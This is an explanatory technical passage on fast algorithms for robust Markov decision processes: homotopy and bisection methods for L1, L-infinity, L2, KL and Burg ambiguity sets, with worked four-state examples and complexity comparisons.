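The first move sends probability to state 2, although state 4 has a lower z, because this lowers the average more per unit of budget. Moving one unit of probability from state 1 to state 2 lowers the average by 2.0 and uses 2 units of budget, or 1.0 per unit. Moving it to state 4 lowers the average by 2.9 but uses 3 units, or about 0.97 per unit. With a budget of 0.4, moving probability straight to state 4 would lower the average only to about 0.913, compared with 0.90 through state 2.

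Once state 1 is empty, the best remaining option is to move the same 0.2 from state 2 to state 4. Per unit moved, this lowers the average by 0.9 and uses a net 1 of the budget, because it uses 2 at state 4 and frees 1 at state 2. This exchange ends at a budget of 0.6. State 2 is then back at its nominal probability of 0.3, and the distribution is the same as if the 0.2 had moved directly from state 1 to state 4.

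State 2 becomes a donor again at the end, but on worse terms for nature. It is now giving up its own nominal probability, so the cost per unit is 2 + 1 = 3 instead of 2 − 1 = 1, and the slope is −0.3 instead of −0.9. State 3 goes before it because its higher z more than makes up for its higher weight. Over the whole path the probability of state 2 rises from 0.3 to 0.5, falls back to 0.3, stays there while state 3 empties, and then falls to 0. (The 2018 paper lists only the first three exchanges. The later versions add the fourth.)

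A dual solution can confirm that using state 2 as a stopover is optimal. With a budget of 0.5, the path gives p = (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3), whose average is 0.81. The values x = 1.8, y = (0.9, −0.9, −0.3, −1.8) and λ = 0.9 satisfy all the dual constraints, and the resulting lower bound is

1.8 + (0.18 − 0.27 − 0.09 − 0.36) − 0.45 = 0.81

The two values are equal, so no allowed distribution has a lower average. On every piece of the path, including this one, the multiplier λ is the negative of the slope of the current exchange.

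### Exchanges with equal slopes

The description so far assumes that no two exchanges on the list have the same slope. Ho and colleagues make this assumption in their proofs, and it also ensures that each budget has only one worst-case distribution. An arbitrarily small change to z can make all the slopes different, and its effect on q is also arbitrarily small.

Ties are common in practice, and many are harmless. The example with equal weights has several because its values of z are evenly spaced. For instance, the exchanges 1 → 3 and 2 → 4 both have slope −1, but this tie is harmless because state 1 is already empty when the method reaches them.

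Other ties can give a wrong answer. If z₁ in the weighted example is 2.7 instead of 2.9, the exchanges 1 → 2 and 1 → 4 and the return 2 → 4 all have slope −0.9. If the return comes first in the sorted list, the method skips it, because state 2 has nothing to return yet. If 1 → 2 comes next, it moves 0.2 into state 2, but the method has already passed the only exchange that could move this probability on. Every computed value beyond a budget of 0.4 is then too high, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

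Rounding errors can also put two slopes in the wrong order when they are nearly equal but not exactly tied. The implementation by Ho and colleagues therefore keeps a queue of all exchanges whose slopes are within a small tolerance of the latest slope and checks whether any of them have become possible.

### Dropping dominated receivers

Following the path takes little computation because each exchange changes only two probabilities. Most of the computing time goes into building and sorting the list, which can contain on the order of S² exchanges and so takes time proportional to S² log S to sort. This is a much better bound than the S^4.5 for a general solver, but Ho and colleagues found that, in practice, a version that sorted every pair was only about as fast as a leading commercial solver.

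Removing states that can never be receivers shortens the list. State i is dominated if some other state j has a z and a weight that are both no larger than those of state i, with at least one strictly smaller. Sending probability to state j instead of state i would use no more budget and leave the average no higher, and at least one of the two would be strictly lower. Nature therefore never adds probability to a dominated state, though it may still take probability away from one.

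Finding the remaining receivers takes one sort and one scan:

1. Sort the states by z from lowest to highest, with the lower weight first if two are equal.
2. Keep the first state.
3. Go through the others in order, and keep each one whose weight is lower than every weight kept so far.

In the weighted example, the states are ordered 4, 2, 3, 1, with weights 2, 1, 2, 1. State 4 remains a receiver because it comes first, and state 2 remains one because its weight is lower than state 4's. States 3 and 1 drop out as receivers. The returns from state 1 drop out too, because a state that never receives has nothing to return. This shortens the list from nine exchanges to six. With equal weights, only the state with the lowest z remains a receiver, which is why state 4 was the only one in the first example.

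Dropping these states is safe only if the better receiver can always take more probability. An analyst who caps individual probabilities, as in the earlier p₄ ≤ 0.4, therefore cannot use the shortened list unchanged.

### What quasi-linear means here

An algorithm is quasi-linear if its running time grows in proportion to the size of its input times a logarithm. Whether the homotopy method is quasi-linear depends on C, the number of distinct weights. The scan keeps at most one state of each weight as a possible receiver, so there are at most C receivers. With S donors, the list has on the order of CS exchanges.

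The last column of the table gives the value of each formula for 1,000 states, using base-2 logarithms and leaving out constant factors. These values indicate relative growth and do not predict running times.

| Case | Time for one state and action | For S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, no robustness | S | 1,000 |
| Equal weights | S log S | about 10,000 |
| C distinct weights (here C = 5) | CS log(CS) | about 61,000 |
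| All weights different | S² log S | about 10 million |
| General linear programming solver | S^4.5 | about 30 trillion |

The method's worst-case running time is quasi-linear when the weights are equal or take a fixed number of distinct values, and roughly quadratic when every state may have its own weight. Rounding the weights to a few levels therefore gives a much better guarantee, but it slightly changes the ambiguity set.

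The quadratic case arises only when weights fall steadily as z rises, so that no state dominates another. If the weights are unrelated to z, very few receivers remain. The state with the kth lowest z remains only if it has the lowest weight among the first k, which has probability 1/k. For 1,000 states with different weights in random order, the expected number of remaining receivers is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, so the list is typically about as long as it would be with seven or eight distinct weights.

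Forbidding transitions with zero nominal probability reduces S in these formulas and also shrinks the linear program. The bounds don't depend on an accuracy setting, because in exact arithmetic the method finds the exact worst case in a limited number of steps.

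## How does bisection split one budget across several actions?

The homotopy method handles one action at a time, but in an s-rectangular set, nature must also split the shared budget κ among the actions. The computation needed to solve the linear program for this case grows steeply with the number of actions.

In 2018, Ho and colleagues replaced that program with a search for a single number, the value of the state. They knew of no earlier specialised algorithm for s-rectangular sets. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui had used bisection in 2005, but for an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP.

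### From probabilities to budgets

Let ξₐ be the part of the budget that nature spends on action a. The lowest average it can then cause for that action is qₐ(ξₐ), the response function that the homotopy method computes. The robust Bellman update for the state becomes

max over d [ min over ξ of Σₐ dₐ qₐ(ξₐ) ]

where the budgets ξₐ are non-negative and add up to at most κ. Nature now has A numbers to choose instead of A whole distributions.

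A simpler question leads to the same answer. Can nature hold every action to a value of at most u? The cheapest way to do so for action a costs

qₐ⁻¹(u) = minimum of Σᵢ wₐᵢ |pᵢ − p̄ₐᵢ| over all distributions p with p·zₐ ≤ u

This cost is zero if the action's nominal value is already u or less. It is infinite if u lies below the smallest entry of zₐ, because no distribution has an average that low. In between, it is the response curve read from the value axis to the budget axis. Nature can hold every action to u exactly when these costs add up to at most κ, and the value of the state is the smallest u that passes this test:

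minimise u subject to Σₐ qₐ⁻¹(u) ≤ κ

If u passes the test, nature can make every action worth u or less. Every mixture of actions is then worth u or less too, so no policy guarantees more than u. This proves half of the claim, but the other half, that some policy guarantees the smallest such u, still needs a proof.

### Why the two problems have the same value

The proof by Ho and colleagues first reverses the order of play. In the original problem, the decision maker commits to d and nature replies. If nature has to commit to its split first, the value is at least as high, because the decision maker can respond to that split. The two values are equal here by a standard minimax theorem, since the objective is linear in d and convex in the budgets, and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets.

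This step needs convex response functions. Suppose instead that nature has a budget of 1 and can make only all-or-nothing changes. Each of two actions is worth 1 unless nature uses the full budget on it, which makes it worth 0. The decision maker's best guarantee is 0.5, achieved by choosing each action with equal probability. But bringing both actions below 1 would take a budget of 2, so the smallest u that passes the test is 1, twice the true guarantee.

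Once nature has committed to a split, the decision maker faces A fixed numbers and can simply take the largest. The problem is now

min over ξ [ max over a of qₐ(ξₐ) ]

(This does not make a deterministic policy optimal in the original problem, where nature responds to d.) Nature chooses the split that minimizes the largest qₐ(ξₐ) over all actions. To reach a given target u, it needs qₐ(ξₐ) ≤ u for every action. Each condition depends only on that action's own budget, so nature uses the least total budget by giving each action the minimum it needs, qₐ⁻¹(u). This gives the test above.

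### An example with two actions

Action 1 is the four-state example, and action 2 has the same z but different nominal probabilities. All weights are 1, and the actions share a budget of 0.8.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| p̄, action 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| p̄, action 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Action 2 has the same exchanges as action 1, with the same slopes of −1.5, −1 and −0.5, but different amounts of probability to move. The breakpoints of the two response functions are:

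| | Start | After 1 → 4 | After 2 → 4 | After 3 → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1: budget | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Action 1: value | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Action 2: budget | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Action 2: value | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Always taking action 1 guarantees only 1.6, as before, and always taking action 2 only 1.3.

The smallest u that passes the test is 1.85. Pushing action 1 down to 1.85 uses 0.4 of the budget for the first exchange and 0.15 for part of the second, or 0.55 in total. Pushing action 2 down to 1.85 uses 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. Together these use the whole budget of 0.8.

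The policy that guarantees 1.85 takes each action half the time. Mixing helps, even though action 2 is worth less than action 1 at every equal budget below 1.8, because nature must either divide its budget between the actions or leave one untouched. If each action had its own budget of 0.8, nature could hold action 1 to 1.6 and action 2 to 1.3 at the same time, and adding action 2 would gain nothing.

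### Bisection on the value

As u rises, each action becomes cheaper to hold down, so the total cost never increases. If some u passes the test, every higher u does too. Bisection can therefore close in on the smallest one:

1. Start with a value that fails the test, u_min, and a value that passes, u_max.
2. Compute the total cost at the midpoint.
3. If it is at most κ, the midpoint becomes the new u_max. Otherwise it becomes the new u_min.
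4. Repeat until the interval is no wider than 2ε, where ε is the error that the user will accept, and return its midpoint.

The largest nominal value among the actions, 2.6 in the example, always passes, because keeping every action's value at or below it uses none of the budget. The smallest entry of z is 1, and lowering both actions' values to 1 would take a budget of 3.2, more than is available, so 1 fails.

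| Midpoint u | Cost for action 1 | Cost for action 2 | Total | Passes? | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | no | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| 2.2 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | yes | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.53 | yes | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | yes | 1.8 to 1.9 |

With ε = 0.05, the search stops here and returns 1.85, which happens to be exact. An accuracy of one millionth would take 20 tests.

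Like the dual bound of the linear program, the lower end of the interval is the safer result if the search stops early, because the midpoint can be slightly above the true value. Nature cannot enforce a value that fails the test, so some policy guarantees at least that value.

### Searching the breakpoints instead

For weighted L1 sets, the tolerance is unnecessary. Each function qₐ⁻¹ is piecewise linear and changes slope only at the values where the response function has a breakpoint. The sum of these functions is therefore linear between neighbouring breakpoints on the combined list for all actions, and finding where it equals κ takes one linear equation.

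The exact method merges the breakpoint values of all actions into one sorted list and runs the same search over positions in that list. Each step tests the middle entry of those that remain, and the search ends when the failing and passing values are neighbours. The example has seven different breakpoint values:

| Value u | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
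| Total cost | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0 |

The search first checks the middle entry, 1.9, which requires a budget of 0.7 and so fits within the available 0.8. It then checks 1.4, one of the three values below, which requires 1.7 and doesn't fit. These two values are neighbours in the table, so the answer lies between them, where the required budget changes linearly. Since 0.8 is nine tenths of the way from 1.7 to 0.7, the answer is nine tenths of the way from 1.4 to 1.9, which is 1.85. The search needs only these two entries, and the full table is only for illustration.

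Two cases need a separate check. If κ is large enough to reach the lowest value on the list, that value is the answer. If the failing neighbour lies below the smallest z of some action, reaching it would require an infinite budget, so interpolation is impossible. The passing neighbour is then the answer, since nature cannot push that action any lower.

Ho and colleagues combined the two methods for their 2018 timings. Their program halves the interval of values, as in ordinary bisection, until no breakpoint remains inside it, and then solves the linear equation.

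### The cost for one state

In their 2020 preprint, Ho and colleagues bound the combined time of the homotopy method and the breakpoint search for one state by a constant times

S²A log(SA) + A log S · log(SA)

Computing and sorting the response functions of all A actions takes time proportional to S²A log S. Each function has at most about S² breakpoints, so merging the A sorted lists adds S²A log A. Together, these make up the first term. The second term is the time for the search, which runs about log(SA) tests and looks up one position in each of the A lists per test. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the first term is about 130 million and the second about 1,300. The final version of the paper, *Partial Policy Iteration for Robust MDPs*, leaves out the second term.

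If the weights take only C distinct values, each response function has at most about CS breakpoints, and the bound falls to CSA log(CSA). The table lists the values of the leading terms, again using base-2 logarithms and omitting constant factors.

| Update for one state | Time | For S = 1,000 and A = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no robustness | SA | 10,000 |
| Equal weights | SA log(SA) | about 130,000 |
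| C distinct weights (here C = 5) | CSA log(CSA) | about 780,000 |
| All weights different | S²A log(SA) | about 130 million |
| General linear programming solver | S^4.5·A^4.5 | 10¹⁸ |

Sharing the budget therefore adds far less computation than it does with a general solver. In the leading term, only the merging adds work, raising log S to log(SA), an increase of about a third in the example.

The method stores up to about S² breakpoints for each action, or S²A numbers in all. A table of nominal transition probabilities for the whole MDP takes the same order of memory.

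Ho and colleagues timed bisection against Gurobi, a commercial solver, on the update of a single state in problems with 25 to 200 states and as many actions as states. They report that bisection was generally 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, and that its lead grew with problem size. At 200 states, it was 1,500 times faster on an inventory problem and 49,000 times faster on randomly generated problems. The robust update with bisection still took about ten times as long as an ordinary update.

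### Recovering the policy and the worst case

The search returns only the value u. Policy iteration, which improves a policy round by round, also needs the action probabilities that achieve u. The slopes of the response functions give these probabilities.

The first step is to compute nature's budgets, ξₐ = qₐ⁻¹(u). An action whose nominal value is below u gets no budget, and the decision maker never takes it. Every other action ends up worth exactly u. Let sₐ be the steepness of its response function at ξₐ, meaning the slope without its minus sign. If no steepness is zero, the optimal probabilities are inversely proportional to steepness:

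dₐ = (1/sₐ) / Σ_b (1/s_b)

where the sum runs over the actions worth exactly u.

Nature must have nothing to gain from moving budget between actions. A small unit of budget on action a lowers that action's value by sₐ, but lowers the policy's value by only dₐsₐ, because the decision maker takes the action a fraction dₐ of the time. The formula makes this product the same for all the actions in use. Since the response functions are convex, adding budget to an action never does more damage per unit than this, and removing budget never undoes less. No other split can therefore lower the policy's value further.

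In the example, both response functions have slope −1 at the chosen budgets, so each probability is one half. A unit of budget lowers the policy's value by 0.5, whichever action nature allocates it to.

The two-action example solved earlier by linear programming has unequal slopes. Nature spends 0.36 on action 1, where the steepness is 1.5, and 0.44 on action 2, where it is 1. Normalizing the inverses, 2/3 and 1, gives d = (0.4, 0.6), the same policy as before. Probability times steepness is 0.6 for both actions, which matches the λ from the linear program.

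If an action's budget falls exactly on a breakpoint, any steepness between those of the two pieces that meet there gives an optimal policy. With κ = 0.7 instead of 0.8, the value in this example is 1.9 and action 2's budget falls on its first breakpoint, where the steepness drops from 1.5 to 1. Every policy that takes action 1 between 50% and 60% of the time is optimal in this case.

A response function with a steepness of zero needs its own rule. Suppose a third action always leads to an outcome worth 2, so its response function is flat because nature cannot change its value. Holding the other two actions to 2 takes a budget of only 0.53, but no budget can push the third below 2, so the value of the state is 2 and the rest of the budget goes unused. The decision maker can guarantee this value by always taking the third action.

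This rule must apply only to actions worth exactly u. If the safe outcome were worth 1 instead of 2, the response function would still be flat, but the action would be a poor choice. The 2018 statement by Ho and colleagues requires only a zero slope. Taken literally, it would put all the probability on this action and guarantee only 1 when 1.85 is possible. The later versions add the missing condition.

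The budgets also determine the worst-case transition probabilities. Following each action's homotopy path until it has used its share gives

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, action 1 (budget 0.55) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 1.85 |
| p, action 2 (budget 0.25) | 0 | 0.275 | 0.3 | 0.425 | 1.85 |

*Partial Policy Iteration for Robust MDPs* proves that the recovered policy and budgets form a saddle point, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Nature may have other equally good replies to the policy, but only the split that makes the actions equally valuable leaves the decision maker no reason to switch. For example, against the half-and-half policy, budgets of 0.6 and 0.2 also hold the average to 1.85, but action 1 is then worth 1.8 and action 2 is worth 1.9, so a decision maker who knew this split would switch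 to action 2.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

Policy iteration also has to find the worst-case value of a policy that is already fixed. This looks like an easier version of the same problem, since the decision maker no longer chooses anything, but bisection on u doesn't work for it. Its derivation relied on the decision maker taking the best action after nature's split. Against a fixed policy π, nature has no reason to make the actions equally valuable. It simply minimises the weighted sum

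Σₐ πₐ qₐ(ξₐ), with the budgets adding up to at most κ

Consider a policy that takes action 1 three quarters of the time. The first piece of action 1's response function lowers the policy's value by 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 per unit of budget, and the second piece lowers it by 0.75. The steepest piece for action 2 lowers it by only 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so nature allocates the whole budget of 0.8 to action 1. Actions 1 and 2 are then worth 1.6 and 2.2, and the policy is worth 0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 2.2 = 1.75. The test on u would still return 1.85 because it does not involve the policy.

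Ho and colleagues instead replace the fixed limit on the budget with a penalty of λ for each unit nature uses. Nature can then decide about each action separately, using more budget on an action as long as each unit lowers the policy's value by more than λ. A higher penalty reduces the total used, so bisection can find the λ at which nature uses exactly κ.

In formal terms, this price maximises

Σₐ min over ξₐ [ πₐ qₐ(ξₐ) + λξₐ ] − λκ

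For any λ ≥ 0, this expression is a lower bound on the policy's worst-case value, because the penalty for a split within the budget is at most λκ. By linear programming duality, the largest such bound equals the worst-case value. The expression is concave in λ, and its slope is the total amount of budget nature uses minus κ, so λ should increase when nature uses more than κ and decrease when it uses less.

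| Price λ | Spending on action 1 | Spending on action 2 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.70 |
| 0.75 | anything from 0.4 to 1.0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.65 |

At 0.75, nature is indifferent about how far to follow the second piece for action 1, so it can spend exactly 0.8. The bound therefore equals the value found directly.

Bisection can search for the Lagrange multiplier on the budget between zero and the steepest initial slope of any response function, since nature uses none of the budget when the multiplier is above that slope. In the example, the range is 0 to 1.5, and the answer happens to be its midpoint, 0.75. In general, the multiplier that balances the budget is either zero or the slope of some piece of a response function multiplied by the probability of its action, so this search can also be exact. If the multiplier is zero, the budget is large enough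 for nature to do all the damage it can.

Both searches use the same kind of response functions, but when Ho and colleagues evaluate a policy, they define z as r − γv instead of r + γv. The definitions agree because they treat the evaluation as nature's own MDP, in which v has the opposite sign.

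## What replaces the homotopy method for other ambiguity sets?

The homotopy method works for weighted L1 sets because an algorithm can identify in advance the corners that nature's path visits in the linear program, but sets with curved boundaries have no such list of corners.

A limit on the sum of squared deviations shows the difficulty. In the four-state example, z = (4, 3, 2, 1) and p̄ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1). With a small budget, nature does best by changing all four probabilities at once, each in proportion to the distance of its z from the mean of 2.5. Lowering the average by Δ in this way uses a budget of Δ²/5, so the response function begins as

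q(ξ) = 2.6 − √(5ξ)

This curve has no straight segments to follow from one breakpoint to the next. Most of its values are also irrational, so a computer can only approximate them. Ho and colleagues conclude that the homotopy methods for the L1 and L∞ norms do not appear to extend to other ambiguity sets.

### Carrying the homotopy over to L∞

An L∞ set with budget ξ contains every distribution in which no probability differs from its nominal value by more than ξ. Its sides are flat, so a homotopy is still possible, and Behzadian, Petrik and Ho developed one in *Fast Algorithms for L∞-Constrained S-Rectangular Robust MDPs* (2021). They argue that modelers find a limit on the change in each probability more natural than a limit on total deviation.

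For one action with a known budget, a simple older procedure is enough. It sets every probability to its lower limit, then goes through the states in order of increasing z, raising each probability toward its upper limit until the total reaches 1. But when several actions share a budget, the bisection method needs the whole response function.

Under L1, only two probabilities change at a time. Under L∞, a larger ξ loosens the limits on every state, so all the probabilities may change together. Counting constraints still narrows down the possibilities. The linear program has S variables, and S constraints hold with equality at a corner. One of these is the total probability, so every state except one must sit at a limit. This gives each state one of four roles:

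| Role | Probability | Change per unit of ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | p̄ᵢ + ξ | +1 |
| Donor | p̄ᵢ − ξ | −1 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Trader (exactly one) | whatever makes the total 1 | number of donors minus number of receivers |

The receivers have the lowest values of z, the trader comes next, and the donors and empty states have the highest. The method therefore starts with the trader in the middle of the sorted list and follows the path until one of three things happens:

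- A donor reaches zero and becomes empty.
- The trader reaches zero and becomes empty.
- The trader reaches its own lower limit and becomes a donor.

When the trader changes role, the receiver with the highest z becomes the new trader. In the four-state example, state 3 is the trader throughout:

| ξ | p | q(ξ) | Slope of the next piece | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | 2.6 | −4 | start |
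| 0.2 | (0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 1.8 | −2 | state 1 is empty |
| 0.3 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.4) | 1.6 | −1 | state 2 is empty |
| 0.9 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | state 3 is empty |

On the first piece there are two donors and one receiver, so the trader gains probability as fast as the receiver does. At ξ = 0.2 the total deviation is 0.8, the same as the L1 budget in the earlier sections, but the average falls to 1.8 rather than 1.6 because the cap on each entry stops nature from sending all the probability to state 4.

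The path has at most about 3S/2 breakpoints. Recomputing the whole distribution at each of them takes time proportional to S², and Behzadian and colleagues found that this version was no faster than a linear programming solver. Their final algorithm stores only the trader's probability, the sums of z over the donors and over the receivers, and a queue of donors. Sorting then takes the most time, proportional to S log S for each action. Bisection combines the actions as before, for a total time proportional to SA log(SA) per state. The method covers only unweighted L∞ sets.

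### Projection instead of the whole curve

For curved sets, Ho and colleagues do without the response function. Bisection only ever asks how much budget nature needs to hold an action to a particular value. Their framework computes that number directly for each guess. Let β be the guess (written u in the previous section), and let d(p, p̄) be the measure of deviation. The problem for one action is

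minimise d(p, p̄) over all distributions p with p·z ≤ β

This is a projection, because it finds the distribution closest to p̄ among those whose average is low enough. The bisection then adds up the minimum deviations of all the actions and compares the total with κ, as before.

The framework needs a separate deviation for each action, so it excludes both ellipsoids that couple the actions in other ways and models in which a few hidden factors drive the transitions.

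The projections also supply the policy. Let α be the extra budget that nature needs per unit reduction in β, which is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint p·z ≤ β. It is the reciprocal of the steepness of the response function. The previous section's rule, which made action probabilities inversely proportional to steepness, therefore becomes

dₐ = αₐ / Σ_b α_b

The running time follows from counting projections. Suppose that one projection takes time h(S) and that no reward is negative. No value can then exceed R̄, the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. Narrowing the range from R̄ to an accuracy of ε takes about log₂(R̄/ε) guesses. Each guess requires A projections, and there are S states, so updating all of them takes time proportional to

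AS · h(S) · log(R̄/ε)

Apart from the logarithm, this is h(S)/S times the AS² of an ordinary update. If rewards are at most 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, then R̄ = 100 and the search needs 14 guesses.

Some projections have no exact numerical solution. Ho and colleagues prove that the update still reaches accuracy ε if each projection is accurate to within

δ = εκ / (2AR̄ + Aε)

This is enough because the total budget that nature needs is convex in β. As β rises, the total falls from κ at the true value to zero at or before R̄, so at a guess that is wrong by t, it differs from κ by at least tκ/R̄. Errors in the A projections can shift the total by at most Aδ, so they can affect the test only if t is at most AδR̄/κ. This bound is less than ε/2, so any guess they affect is already close enough.

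The required accuracy can be strict. With 10 actions, κ = 0.1 and the numbers above, δ is about 0.0000005. But each extra digit of accuracy adds only three or four halvings to a bisection.

### Weighted L1: one variable instead of S

For weighted L1 sets, linear programming duality reduces the projection to a search over α alone. The minimum deviation equals the maximum over α ≥ 0 of

(p̄·z − β)α − Σᵢ p̄ᵢ [zᵢα − m(α) − wᵢ]₊

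where m(α) is the smallest value of zⱼα + wⱼ over all states j, and [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is concave and piecewise linear, with at most 2S − 3 breakpoints.

In the four-state example with β = 1.6, it becomes

α − 0.2[3α − 2]₊ − 0.3[2α − 2]₊ − 0.4[α − 2]₊

The slope is 1 up to α = 2/3, then 0.4 up to α = 1, and negative after that. The maximum is 0.8, at α = 1. This equals the budget that gave a worst case of 1.6 in the earlier sections. The breakpoints at 2/3, 1 and 2 are the reciprocals of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the steepnesses of the three homotopy exchanges.

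When the weights differ, the dual saves time by avoiding the homotopy method's long list of donor-receiver pairs. In the dual, each possible receiver corresponds to a line, zⱼα + wⱼ, and m(α) is the lower envelope of these lines, meaning the lowest value at each α. After sorting the lines by slope, the algorithm finds the envelope in one scan by discarding lines that are never the lowest. A binary search along the envelope then finds where each state starts to give up its nominal probability. The whole projection takes time proportional to S log S.

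The weighted example from the homotopy section has z = (2.9, 0.9, 1.5, 0) and w = (1, 1, 2, 2). Its breakpoints are at α = 1, 1.11, 2.67 and 3.33. These are the reciprocals of the steepnesses of the four exchanges that moved probability.

For all states together, the worst-case time falls from AS³ log S to AS² log S, times a factor of log(R̄/ε) for the guesses. This factor-of-S improvement applies when every state may have its own weight. If the weights take only a few distinct values, the homotopy bound also grows roughly as S². Because the guesses add work, the method with the better bound may still be slower on a small problem.

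### Weighted L2: two piecewise linear equations

The weighted L2 deviation is Σᵢ wᵢ²(pᵢ − p̄ᵢ)². Setting the derivatives of the projection problem to zero gives every probability in terms of two unknowns, α and γ′:

pᵢ = [p̄ᵢ + (γ′ − αzᵢ) / (2wᵢ²)]₊

Here γ′ is the multiplier on the total probability and is unrelated to the discount factor. Two equations determine the unknowns, which require the probabilities to sum to 1 and the average of z under them to equal β.

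Both equations are piecewise linear because each state contributes a linear term until its probability reaches zero. For every α, exactly one γ′ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm traces this γ′ as α changes and records the points where a state's probability reaches zero or becomes positive. These points separate at most 2S linear pieces, which the algorithm then searches for the one where the average equals β. Each piece takes O(S) time, so the projection takes O(S²) and updating all states takes O(AS³).

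The path of γ′ does not depend on β, so the algorithm traces it once per action and reuses it for every guess. This is also a homotopy, but it follows the multiplier α instead of the budget. Although the response function is curved, the probabilities still move along straight lines as α grows.

With equal weights, all four probabilities change at the start of the path in the four-state example. The probability of state 1 reaches zero when the average has fallen to 1.93. After that, states 2 and 4 exchange probability, and state 3 stays at 0.467. At an average of 1.87, p = (0, 0.200, 0.467, 0.333).

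### Kullback-Leibler divergence: exponential reweighting

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures deviation through ratios of probabilities:

d(p, p̄) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p̄ᵢ)

where log is the natural logarithm. Analysts often use it because they can set the budget from the number of observations behind p̄.

The form of the worst case follows from considering a small exchange. Moving a little probability from state j to state i changes the average by zᵢ − zⱼ per unit. It changes the divergence by log(pᵢ/p̄ᵢ) − log(pⱼ/p̄ⱼ) per unit. At the optimum, the ratio between these two changes must be the same for every pair of states, since otherwise nature could reach the same average with less divergence. The logarithm of pᵢ/p̄ᵢ must therefore fall in a straight line as zᵢ rises, which means that

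pᵢ is proportional to p̄ᵢ · exp(−αzᵢ)

Nature multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially with z, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger α shifts more probability towards the bad states.

For α = 1 in the four-state example, the products p̄ᵢ · exp(−zᵢ) are 0.0037, 0.0149, 0.0541 and 0.0368. Dividing by their sum of 0.1095 gives the third row:

| α | p | Average of z | Divergence |
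|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | 2.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.090, 0.222, 0.488, 0.201) | 2.20 | 0.098 |
| 1 | (0.033, 0.136, 0.494, 0.336) | 1.87 | 0.344 |
| 2 | (0.003, 0.034, 0.338, 0.625) | 1.42 | 1.00 |

A projection runs this calculation in reverse: it starts with β and looks for the α whose average equals β. It is enough to maximise

−βα − log Σᵢ p̄ᵢ exp(−αzᵢ)

The slope of this function is the reweighted average minus β, so bisection can raise α when the average is above β and lower it when the average is below β. Each step needs one pass over the states. The starting range is 0 to log(1/p̄_min)/(β − z_min), where p̄_min is the smallest nominal probability and z_min is the smallest entry of z.

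For any multiplier α ≥ 0, the expression above is a lower bound on the divergence that nature needs, so a search that stops early and returns this value cannot overstate that divergence.

### Burg entropy

Burg entropy reverses the roles of p and p̄ in the divergence:

d(p, p̄) = Σᵢ p̄ᵢ log(p̄ᵢ / pᵢ)

Its worst case divides each nominal probability by a straight-line function of z instead of multiplying it by an exponential:

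pᵢ = p̄ᵢ / (1 + c(zᵢ − β))

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ho and colleagues rescale it to lie between 0 and 1 and find it by bisection. Unlike the range for KL, this range does not grow when a nominal probability is very small.

### The same average under five measures

The choice of measure changes which dynamics count as the worst case. The table shows the cheapest way to bring the average in the four-state example down to 1.87 under each measure, with equal weights:

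| Measure | State 1 (z = 4) | State 2 (z = 3) | State 3 (z = 2) | State 4 (z = 1) | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal p̄ | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 |
| L1 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.400 | 0.366 | 0.533 |
| L2 (squared) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.109 |
| L∞ | 0.017 | 0.117 | 0.583 | 0.283 | 0.183 |
| KL | 0.033 | 0.136 | 0.494 | 0.336 | 0.344 |
| Burg | 0.070 | 0.150 | 0.358 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

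The L1 solution reduces the probability of state 1 to zero and leaves that of state 3 unchanged, because each unit of probability moved adds the same amount to the L1 distance. Under KL, a small change to any probability adds almost nothing to the divergence, but each further unit adds more. Nature therefore changes every probability a little and reduces none to zero.

Under KL divergence, a large enough budget allows a state's probability to fall to zero. For example, putting all the probability on state 4 has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.30, so a budget of that size allows it. Under Burg entropy, the deviation grows without limit as any pᵢ with a positive nominal value approaches zero, so no finite budget allows that probability to reach zero.

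For both KL and Burg sets, Ho and colleagues drop the states whose nominal probability is zero, so nature can never introduce a transition that is missing from the nominal model. If p̄ is estimated from a short record, this rules out transitions that are rare but possible, even with a larger budget.

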